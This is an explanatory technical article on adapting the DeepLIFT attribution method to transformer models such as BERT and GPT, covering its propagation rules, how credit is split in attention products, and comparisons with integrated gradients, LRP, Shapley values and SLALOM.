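# Applying DeepLIFT to transformer models such as BERT and GPT

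## How DeepLIFT works and what a transformer computes

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input a positive or negative score for its share in the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tried it on convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits and simulated DNA sequences. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer, the type of network behind the language models BERT and GPT, for machine translation. Explaining BERT or GPT with DeepLIFT is difficult mostly because a transformer contains several operations for which the DeepLIFT paper has no rule, and because text offers no obvious neutral input to compare with.

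### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT compares a network's output on an input with its output on a reference, a neutral or default input that the user picks, and divides the difference among the features of the actual input. For example, if a sentiment classifier gives a film review a score of 3.2 and the reference a score of 0.4, DeepLIFT divides the difference of 2.8 among the words of the review. Choosing a different reference could change this difference.

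In symbols, let $t$ be the output of interest, $t^0$ its value on the reference input, and $\Delta t = t - t^0$ its difference from reference. If the neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together suffice to compute $t$, each one receives a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$, and the contributions must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t .$$

This requirement is called summation-to-delta. On its own, it doesn't determine how much each word in a review contributes, because 2.8 can be divided among the words in countless ways.

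In the 2017 paper, the user chooses only the reference input. Running the network on that input gives each hidden neuron its reference activation. If a neuron computes $x = f(i_1, i_2, \dots)$, its reference activation is $x^0 = f(i_1^0, i_2^0, \dots)$, where $i_1^0, i_2^0, \dots$ are the reference activations of its inputs. For images of digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an image of zeros, the background colour. For DNA, they used the expected frequency of each letter, or shuffled the sequence several times and averaged the results. It is much less clear what the reference should be for a sentence.

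To get from the output back to the input, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the input's difference from reference:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a partial derivative, except that the step from $x^0$ to $x$ is finite. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do. For inputs $x_i$, hidden neurons $y_k$ and output $z$, the chain rule for multipliers reads

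$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_k m_{\Delta y_k \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_k}.$$

The chain rule preserves summation-to-delta. Multiplying both sides by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over $i$ turns the right-hand side into $\sum_k m_{\Delta y_k \Delta z}\, \Delta y_k$, by summation-to-delta at the lower layer. This equals $\Delta z$ by summation-to-delta at the upper layer. So each elementary operation only needs a rule that satisfies summation-to-delta locally. Every score can then be computed with one forward pass on the reference, one on the actual input and one backward pass.

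### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers fully connected and convolutional layers. If $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, because the bias $b$ is the same in both runs and cancels. Each input contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, its multiplier is the weight $w_i$, and the bias receives no credit.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of a single input, such as the sigmoid, tanh and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. With only one input there is nobody to share with, so the input takes the whole of $\Delta y$:

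$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the fraction becomes numerically unstable, and its limit, the ordinary derivative, can replace it.

A small network shows why this is useful. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with reference $x^0 = 0$ and input $x = 2$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, even though $x$ is the only input that could have changed the output. Breaking the function into steps and applying the two rules gives the following.

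| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Difference | Multiplier to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 (Linear) |
| $u = 1 - x$ | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1/2 (Rescale) |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (Linear) |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The product of the multipliers is $(-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-1) = \tfrac12$. Multiplying this by $\Delta x = 2$ gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The gradient fails at the second step, where the derivative of the ReLU at $u = -1$ is zero, making the whole gradient zero.

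If we replace $x$ with the sum of two inputs, $i_1 + i_2$, each equal to 1, the network behaves like the one Shrikumar and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one input at a time also gives both inputs zero importance. DeepLIFT gives each input 1/2.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the Rescale version of DeepLIFT equals $(x_i - x_i^0)$ times a modified gradient. This gradient replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity $f$ with its average slope between the reference and actual inputs, $(f(z) - f(z^0))/(z - z^0)$. A programmer can therefore implement Rescale with a library's existing backpropagation by overriding only the gradients of the nonlinearities. The proof applies to networks that alternate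 linear maps with one-input nonlinearities and have no units that multiply activations together.

The 2017 paper has a further rule, RevealCancel, for cases where Rescale misleads. Take $\min(i_1, i_2)$, computed as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, with both references at zero. Rescale gives all the credit to whichever input is smaller. RevealCancel splits the difference arriving at the nonlinearity into a positive part $\Delta x^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x^-$, and averages the effect of the positive part with the negative part absent and present:

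$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

with the mirror image for $\Delta y^-$. For the minimum, each input then gets half. RevealCancel did better on digits, but on DNA the cleanest scores came from a mixture, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores, because finite differences do not in general obey the chain rule. This can happen only when the function has at least two inputs, since summation-to-delta determines the score of a single input. A transformer has many inputs, and a programmer can write several of its operations either as one step or as a series of smaller ones, so the scores may depend on that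 choice.

### Inside a transformer block

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index in a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out the whole computation in pseudocode. The model first looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Without the position vectors, the model would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of tokens.

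DeepLIFT has to start from the embedding vectors, since the difference between two vocabulary indices means nothing. A token's score is the sum of the contributions of its vector's coordinates. If the reference has the same length as the actual text, the position vectors are identical in both runs and cancel when one input is subtracted from the other.

The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In attention, three learned linear maps turn the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The model compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ it may use, and mixes the values accordingly:

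$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $s_{ij}$ are the attention scores. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one for each query. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

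Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. This matters for attribution because the softmax is nearly flat in those regions, like the flat part of the ReLU example. Scaling makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. A further linear map combines their outputs. The original transformer had a width of 512 and used eight heads per layer, each working on 64 dimensions.

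Next comes the residual connection: the block adds the attention output to the vector that went in, so the original vector has a direct route upward. Layer normalization then standardizes the result. For a vector $e$ whose coordinates have mean $m$ and variance $v$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(e) = \gamma \odot \frac{e - m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Every coordinate of the output depends on every coordinate of the input, through $m$ and $v$.

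The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It applies a linear map to a wider space (2,048 dimensions in the original transformer), a nonlinearity, and a linear map back. The nonlinearity is the ReLU in the original and the GELU in BERT and GPT-2. The GELU is $x \cdot \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A second residual connection follows. BERT, like the original transformer, normalizes after each residual addition. GPT-2 instead normalizes the input to each layer and doesn't normalize the residual path until after the last block.

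### What there is to explain in BERT and in GPT

According to Phuong and Hutter, the main architectural difference between the two families is which positions attention can use. In BERT, every position can use the whole text, both to its left and to its right. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on unlabelled text, then adapted it to particular tasks by adding one output layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how the training hides 15% of the tokens and has the model recover them from the rest. For classification, BERT places a special token, [CLS], at the start of the text, and a classification head computes class probabilities from that token's final vector.

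For a BERT classifier, DeepLIFT explains one number for the whole text, such as the score for "positive review", and can assign credit for it to any token. Other tasks have other targets. In question answering, where the model marks a passage as the answer, *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) applied DeepLIFT to the words most likely to start and end that passage.

GPT works from left to right, so position $i$ can use only positions up to and including $i$. The final vector at position $i$ gives each token in the vocabulary a score as the possible next token. The model sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero for both the actual input and the reference. An explanation covers one candidate token at one position, and only the text before that candidate can contribute to its score. A passage of 200 generated tokens involves 200 such predictions,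 each with its own contribution scores.

In both cases the natural target is the logit, which is the input to the final softmax or sigmoid, rather than the resulting probability. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the DeepLIFT paper, shows why with a sigmoid applied to $x_1 + x_2$ and references at zero. If $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and $x_1$ receives a contribution of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still nearly 1, and $x_1$ receives only 0.25, even though its contribution to the logit is 100 in both examples.

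Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input that raises all the logits equally would get a nonzero contribution score despite having no effect on the probabilities. The 2017 paper corrects for this by subtracting the input's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. In GPT, the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

### Related methods, and the meaning of faithfulness

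*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, $x_i \cdot \partial S / \partial x_i$. It has an implicit reference of zero and uses only the slope at the actual input, so in the ReLU example it returns $2 \times 0 = 0$. Its scores can also be discontinuous. For a ReLU with a bias of −10, the score of $x$ jumps from 0 to just over 10 as $x$ passes 10, whereas DeepLIFT's contribution rises smoothly from zero.

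*Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference $x^0$ to the input:

$$(x_i - x_i^0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x^0 + \alpha (x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so integrated gradients gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the same as DeepLIFT. Its scores always sum to the output difference and do not depend on how the network is implemented, but they require 20 to 300 gradient computations. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was a good one-step approximation to integrated gradients in most of their tests, especially on simple models.

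*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP starts with the output value itself and distributes it backward layer by layer, keeping the total constant. The basic rule divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LRP as DeepLIFT with every reference activation fixed at zero, a state that a network with biases may not reach on any real input.

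The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For a model, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched from its reference value to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the inputs one at a time. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with reference zero and inputs 1 and 3, each input gets 1/2, whereas integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of inputs, so a faster substitute is attractive. DeepLIFT can serve as one, though *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes its estimates as biased.

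*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, as opposed to how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can be unfaithful even if its scores add up to the correct total. Bach and colleagues construct such an explanation for a linear classifier, in which every input gets the same sign as the prediction, including inputs that count against it. Faithfulness is also hard to test. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if the output falls when the top-scoring features are deleted, the cause may be that the network never saw inputs with deleted features in training.

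### Which operations the 2017 rules cover

The Linear and Rescale rules handle an operation if it is linear in the quantities that change between the two runs, or nonlinear in exactly one of them. Much of a transformer meets this condition, including the GELU. Rescale applies to the GELU as a whole because both factors in its product depend on the same input.

Attention does not qualify, because queries, keys and values all change with the text and the block multiplies them together. Ancona and colleagues showed that Rescale can break summation-to-delta when a network multiplies activations. The 2016 preprint contains a rule for products, but the main text of the 2017 paper leaves it out. *Whatcha lookin' at?* reports this complication with BERT, and its implementation needed a rewritten backward pass.

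Research on LRP has found problems in much the same components. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies two components where gradient times input fails to conserve the total: attention heads and layer normalization. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) finds that AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, amounts to gradient times input with changes to the product, normalization and activation layers but not the linear layers.

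| Operation | Rule in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|
| Adding position vectors to token embeddings | Linear |
| Maps to queries, keys and values; map that combines the heads | Linear |
| Residual additions | Linear, with weights of one |
| Linear maps of the feed-forward layer and the output layer | Linear |
| ReLU or GELU | Rescale (or RevealCancel) |
| Query times key | None: both factors change |
| Softmax over the attention scores | None: each weight depends on all the scores for its query |
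| Attention weight times value | None: both factors change |
| Layer normalization: subtracting the mean, applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | Linear |
| Layer normalization: dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ | None: the divisor depends on every coordinate |

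## Dividing credit among queries, keys and values

The 2017 DeepLIFT rules don't cover the two products in attention, queries times keys and attention weights times values. When both factors in a product differ from their reference activations, part of the change in the product occurs only because both changed, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide that part between the two factors.

### The joint term

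Let $y = ab$, and write $a = a^0 + \Delta a$ and $b = b^0 + \Delta b$. Multiplying out and subtracting $a^0 b^0$ gives

$$\Delta y = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b .$$

A rectangle illustrates the three terms. If it grows from 2 by 3 to 4 by 5, its area increases by 14, from 6 to 20. Lengthening only the first side would add a strip of area 6, and lengthening only the second would add a strip of area 4. The remaining 4 is the corner, which appears only if both sides grow.

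It seems fair to credit each factor with its own strip, since that is what it would add if the other factor stayed at its reference. The corner is the problem. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the contributions

$$C_a = b^0 \Delta a + \lambda\, \Delta a\, \Delta b, \qquad C_b = a^0 \Delta b + (1-\lambda)\, \Delta a\, \Delta b$$

satisfy summation-to-delta. The first side of the rectangle could get anything from 6 to 10.

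Fixing an order would settle the matter. If $a$ changes first, $b$ is still at its reference, so $a$ gets only its strip and $b$ gets the corner as well ($\lambda = 0$). If $b$ changes first, $a$ gets the corner ($\lambda = 1$). But a network has both factors ready when it multiplies them, so neither order describes what it does. The symmetric product rule averages the two orders, which gives each factor half of the joint term. The multipliers are then

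$$m_a = b^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta b = \frac{b + b^0}{2}, \qquad m_b = a^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta a = \frac{a + a^0}{2}.$$

In the rectangle, the sides get 8 and 6. Shrikumar and colleagues derived these multipliers in their 2016 preprint, where they call them only "viable choices".

The rule gives each factor its Shapley value in a two-player game. The players are $a$ and $b$, and the payoff is their product, with any absent player set to its reference value. Player $a$ adds $ab^0 - a^0b^0 = b^0\Delta a$ if it joins first and $ab - a^0b = b\,\Delta a$ if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, $\tfrac12(b + b^0)\Delta a$. RevealCancel averages over the two orders in the same way for the positive and negative parts of one neuron's input.

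Integrated gradients gives the same result as the rule here, because along the straight line from reference to input, the derivative of the product with respect to $a$ is $b^0 + \alpha\Delta b$, which averages to $b^0 + \tfrac12\Delta b$.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) studies functions that, like a product, are linear in each input separately. It shows that methods based on random orders share several desirable properties with the Shapley approach, such as giving no credit to an irrelevant input. The Shapley approach also satisfies anonymity, which means that relabelling the inputs doesn't change their scores. The case for splitting a product's credit equally between its two factors therefore depends on treating them as interchangeable. They are interchangeable in a bare product, but this is more debatable in attention, where a weight sets how much information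 moves and a value is the information. For this reason, some methods freeze the attention weights and credit only the values.

For matrices, let $Y = AB$, and let $\bar A = \tfrac12(A + A^0)$ and $\bar B = \tfrac12(B + B^0)$ be the averages of the actual and reference values. Then

$$\Delta Y = \Delta A\, \bar B + \bar A\, \Delta B .$$

When the expression is multiplied out, the mixed terms $AB^0$ and $A^0B$ cancel, leaving $AB - A^0B^0$. If $M_Y$ holds the multipliers passed back from later layers, the backward pass computes $M_A = M_Y \bar B^{\top}$ and $M_B = \bar A^{\top} M_Y$. This is ordinary backpropagation through a matrix product, except that the multipliers for each factor are computed from the average of the other factor's actual and reference values instead of its actual value. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, includes this form of the rule.

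### Attention weights times values

Suppose a query attends to two tokens, and consider one coordinate of their value vectors. Between the reference and the actual text, the attention weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) and the values from (1, 1) to (4, 1). The output rises from 1 to 3.7, so the difference to divide is 2.7.

The first weight rose by 0.4 and multiplies a value that averages 2.5, so it gets a credit of +1.0. The second weight fell by 0.4 and multiplies a value of 1, so it gets −0.4. The first value rose by 3 and its weight averages 0.7, so it gets +2.1. The second value did not change, so it gets nothing. The credits add up to 2.7. Other ways of dividing the credit give the following results.

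| Division of credit | First weight | Second weight | First value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights change first | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Values change first | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Symmetric product rule | 1.0 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Gradient at the actual input, times difference | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Gradient at the reference, times difference | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first three rows all satisfy summation-to-delta, but they give the two weights a combined credit of 0, 1.2 or 0.6. The gradient at the actual input gives a total of 3.9 because it credits the whole joint term, $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, to the first weight and again to the first value. The gradient at the reference omits the joint term.

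Weights for one query sum to one, so when one rises, others must fall. The −0.4 for the second weight therefore does not mean that the second token lowers the output. If we subtracted 1 from every value in both runs, the output difference would still be 2.7 and the two weights' contributions would still sum to 0.6, but they would be +0.6 and 0 instead of +1.0 and −0.4.

The contributions also differ from the drop in output when one factor is reset to its reference. Resetting the first value to 1 lowers the output by 2.7, from 3.7 to 1.0, although the value's contribution is 2.1. Resetting both weights lowers the output by 1.2, to 2.5, although they contribute 0.6 together. Each reset removes the whole joint term, so the drops sum to 3.9, the same total as with gradients at the actual input.

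Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, measured how much such choices matter in a full network. They applied DeepLIFT-style rules to VMamba, an image classifier that has no attention but at every step multiplies a running state by a coefficient, both of which depend on the image. On 1,000 images, they compared the symmetric rule with two one-sided alternatives. The rank correlation with the symmetric maps was 0.94 when the state received the whole joint term and 0.54 when it received none of it. All three versions satisfied summation-to-delta.

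They also reset parts of the network to their reference values and compared the drop in the output with the credit each part had received. The correlation was between −0.12 and −0.01 for the input-dependent coefficients as a group, which act somewhat like attention weights, and between 0.29 and 0.39 for the content entering the state. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and concerns a different architecture, so its numbers don't carry over to BERT or GPT.

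### Queries times keys

For an attention score, the symmetric rule applies to each coordinate of the dot product, and the contributions add up:

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\bar k_j \cdot \Delta q_i + \bar q_i \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where the bars again mean averages of actual and reference values. The first term is the query's contribution and the second is the key's.

The query and key need not receive equal credit. In one dimension, let the query go from 1 to 3 and the key from 0 to 2, so that the score goes from 0 to 6. The query gets $1 \times 2 = 2$ and the key gets $2 \times 2 = 4$. Changing only the query would leave the score at 0, while changing only the key would raise it to 2. The rule splits only the remaining 4 equally. If both references were zero, the whole product would depend on both changes, and each factor would get half, as in AttnLRP.

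Because attention performs its two multiplications one after the other, the value gets more credit than the query or the key. Without the softmax, for example, the output in one dimension is $q \cdot k \cdot v$. If all three inputs go from 0 to 1, the rule works backward, giving half the credit to the value and half to the score, then splitting the score's half equally between query and key. The value gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each, whereas the Shapley value for three players would give 1/3 to each. The rule therefore matches the Shapley value for each product, but not for the attention layer, let alone for the whole network.

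This discrepancy may be small in practice. VMamba contains a product of three changing factors, and Kakati and Puhan tried all three ways of grouping it into pairs. The resulting maps had rank correlations above 0.99 with those from a direct three-way split. Changing the factors in a fixed order made a bigger difference, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 for the two orders they tried.

### The three routes of a token

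A token's vector $x_j$ affects an attention layer's output in three ways, through a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$ (biases cancel). The value is what the token supplies to other positions. The key affects how much weight those positions give it. The query affects what position $j$ gathers from the rest of the text.

Each route has its own multiplier. Let $m_{o_i}$ be the multiplier arriving at the attention output for position $i$, and $m_{s_{ij}}$ the multiplier for an attention score once the backward pass has gone through the softmax. Then, for one head,

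$$m_{v_j} = \sum_i \bar a_{ij}\, m_{o_i}, \qquad m_{k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i m_{s_{ij}}\, \bar q_i, \qquad m_{q_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_l m_{s_{jl}}\, \bar k_l .$$

The value and key multipliers sum over every position that uses token $j$. The query multiplier sums over every position that token $j$ uses. The chain rule for multipliers then adds the routes:

$$m_{x_j} = W_V^{\top} m_{v_j} + W_K^{\top} m_{k_j} + W_Q^{\top} m_{q_j}.$$

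Other heads add terms of the same form to $m_{x_j}$, and the residual connection adds the multiplier of the vector it feeds into. The token's contribution at this layer is $m_{x_j} \cdot \Delta x_j$.

In the last layer of a BERT classifier, only the query at [CLS] can affect the output, because the classification head uses no other token's vector. The other tokens still affect the output in that layer through their keys and values.

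Suppose $x_j$ has a single coordinate that differs from its reference by 2, and the multipliers for the value, key and query routes are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5. The routes contribute 1.2, 0.6 and −1.0, so the token's score is 0.8. Another token might contribute 0.8 through its value alone. The two would look identical in a heat map, although the first affects the output in three ways that partly cancel.

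This kind of cancellation occurs in VMamba, where a variable can also feed several parts of the computation. When Kakati and Puhan kept only one of the pathways that meet at a shared variable, the contributions summed to between 0.03 and 2.44 times the true output difference. One pathway can exceed the total only if the contributions of the others partly cancel it.

A programmer could report the three routes separately for any one layer, because the backward pass is linear once the multipliers are known. Reporting every sequence of routes through all the layers is impractical, and DeepLIFT is efficient because it avoids listing them. With the residual connection as a fourth route, there are $4^{12}$, or almost 17 million, sequences through the 12 layers of BERT-base, even without counting heads and positions.

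### When two tokens matter only together

Adding up a token's contributions through queries, keys and values gives a single score that hides both how the token affects the output and which other tokens that effect depends on. Two invented sentiment models illustrate the second problem with the phrase "not good". Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and define $g$ the same way for "good". Model A computes $g(1 - 2n)$, so "good" is positive on its own and "not" reverses it. Model B computes $-n$, so "not" lowers the score and "good" has no effect.

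| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 |

Model A is the product of $g$, which goes from 0 to 1, and $1 - 2n$, which goes from 1 to −1. The second factor averages 0, so "good" gets a contribution of $0 \times 1 = 0$. The first factor averages 1/2, so "not" gets $\tfrac12 \times (-2) = -1$. For Model B, the contributions are also 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". DeepLIFT therefore gives the same explanation for a model in which "not" reverses the effect of "good" and for one in which "not" only lowers the score.

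In Model A, "good" gets zero because its own effect of +1 is cancelled by −1, its half of a joint term of −2. If the explanation listed the joint term separately, it would show +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair, and the models would be easy to tell apart. Listing joint terms is difficult because a review of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs, in addition to any larger groups.

### Scoring pairs with self-attention attribution

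Attention already has a number for each pair of positions, so it's natural to attribute the output to those numbers instead of to tokens. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, did this with BERT. Let $A_h$ be the matrix of attention weights of head $h$ in some layer, $A$ the weights of all heads in that layer, and $F(A)$ the model's output as a function of them. The scores are

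$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha .$$

This is integrated gradients with the attention weights as the input and a matrix of zeros as the reference. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps, which took about a second for a text of 128 tokens.

The scores measure something different from DeepLIFT's. In the earlier example, the two connections would get $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, which add up to the whole output of 3.7. The values get no credit because they stay the same along the path. No text could produce the reference, since softmax weights always sum to one. Above the first layer, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, so a connection's score isn't strictly a score for a pair of words.

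Large attention weights often received small scores. In one example, where BERT was used to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, the weights on the separator token [SEP] were large but mattered little. The most important connections ran between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second, a kind of dependence that single-token scores would blur.

Hao and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect what BERT uses by ranking its attention heads by score and removing them in order. Accuracy fell drastically when they removed the top two heads in each layer, but was nearly 97% when they kept only those two. This test used the correct label to choose the heads, which may be why the figure is so high. In a fairer test, they ranked the heads on 200 held-out examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60%, compared with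 about 40% for a ranking based on gradients of the loss. The important heads were similar across three tasks that compare sentences, but different for sentiment classification.

Hao and colleagues attacked the model by taking the highest-scoring word pairs from 3,000 examples and inserting those words into other texts as triggers. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs reduced accuracy on the "entailment" class from 82.87% to 0.8%. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the most effective trigger, which included the word "nowhere", reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 92.79% to 54.95%. The effect was weaker for "not entailment" in another dataset, RTE, where accuracy fell by an average of 12 points.

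These attacks are good evidence that the high-scoring patterns influence BERT. They are weaker evidence that scoring pairs of tokens is useful, because the only baseline was accuracy on unaltered text. Triggers chosen with single-token scores might have worked just as well.

### Can additive scores describe attention at all?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that the problem extends beyond particular phrases. An additive model gives each token a weight and sums the weights, so a second "perfect" in a review adds as much as the first. Their proof considers a text that consists of one token repeated. Without position vectors, every copy has the same value vector. Attention weights sum to one, so the output is that same vector however many copies there are. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input and gives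 the same output. The argument applies to each layer in turn, so adding layers doesn't change the result. A transformer of this kind can only be additive if its output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

Real models have position vectors, and BERT's [CLS] token takes a smaller share of the weight as copies accumulate, so these models can in principle count the copies. Leemann and colleagues reply that later layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which they consider infeasible for a network of reasonable size.

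They also tested unmodified models. They generated texts from ten words with assigned weights, set the log-odds of each label to the sum of the weights of the words in the text, and trained several networks on the result. On texts that repeated "perfect", a plain two-layer ReLU network reproduced the sum fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs, however many layers they had. As a result, Shapley-based scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, although the correct score was always 1.5.

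DeepLIFT can still satisfy summation-to-delta, because the theorem rules out only a single set of token weights fixed for all texts, and DeepLIFT computes new scores for each text. But the result undermines the common reading that removing a token with a score of 0.8 should lower the output by 0.8. When a token is removed, the softmax redistributes its weight among the other tokens, which changes their contributions too.

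As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}} .$$

A token's value is the output for that token alone, and its importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present. This is close to separating the route through attention values from the routes through queries and keys. In a film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

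To compare methods, they removed up to ten tokens from a text and checked how well each explanation predicted the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, a version of LRP for transformers. DeepLIFT was not in the comparison. SLALOM was fitted to texts with tokens removed, which gave it an advantage over LRP but not over LIME or SHAP, which also fit a simple model to such texts. SLALOM no longer had a clear lead when only the ranking of the tokens mattered. In a test averaged over three models, SLALOM and SHAP both scored 0.032 and LRP scored 0.041 (lower is better). So one number per token may be enough to find the important words, even if it poorly predicts how much the output would change without them.

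Even with two numbers per token, SLALOM can't capture negation, because its output is a weighted average of the token values. For Model A, "good" would need a value of 1 and "not" a value of 0, so SLALOM's prediction for "not good" would lie between 0 and 1, but Model A outputs −1.

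## Softmax and layer normalization

DeepLIFT can use the symmetric product rule for the two multiplications in attention, but not for the softmax between them, where raising one score lowers all the other weights. Layer normalization similarly makes each output coordinate depend on all the input coordinates, through their shared mean and variance. The Rescale rule applies only to functions with a single input, so DeepLIFT can't use it directly for either operation.

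### The correction for output layers

Shrikumar and colleagues discussed softmax only as the last step of a classifier, where their 2017 paper subtracts an input's mean contribution over all classes. Their 2016 preprint applied the correction to the weights instead. If $w_{xc}$ is the weight from input $x$ to the logit of class $c$, and there are $n$ classes, the corrected weight is

$$\bar w_{xc} = w_{xc} - \frac1n \sum_{c'} w_{xc'} .$$

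An input with weights 3, 1 and −1 for three classes gets corrected weights of 2, 0 and −2. Weights of 2, 2 and 2 all become 0. The two versions are equivalent for an input that feeds the logits directly, but the newer one also works for inputs many layers before the logits, such as tokens.

The mean-subtraction correction doesn't help inside attention because it leaves the softmax out. That works for a classifier, where the explanation can stop at the logits. In attention, the weights multiply the values, so credit from the output has to pass from the weights back through the softmax to reach the queries and keys. Subtracting a mean doesn't determine how much each score contributed to a change in a weight.

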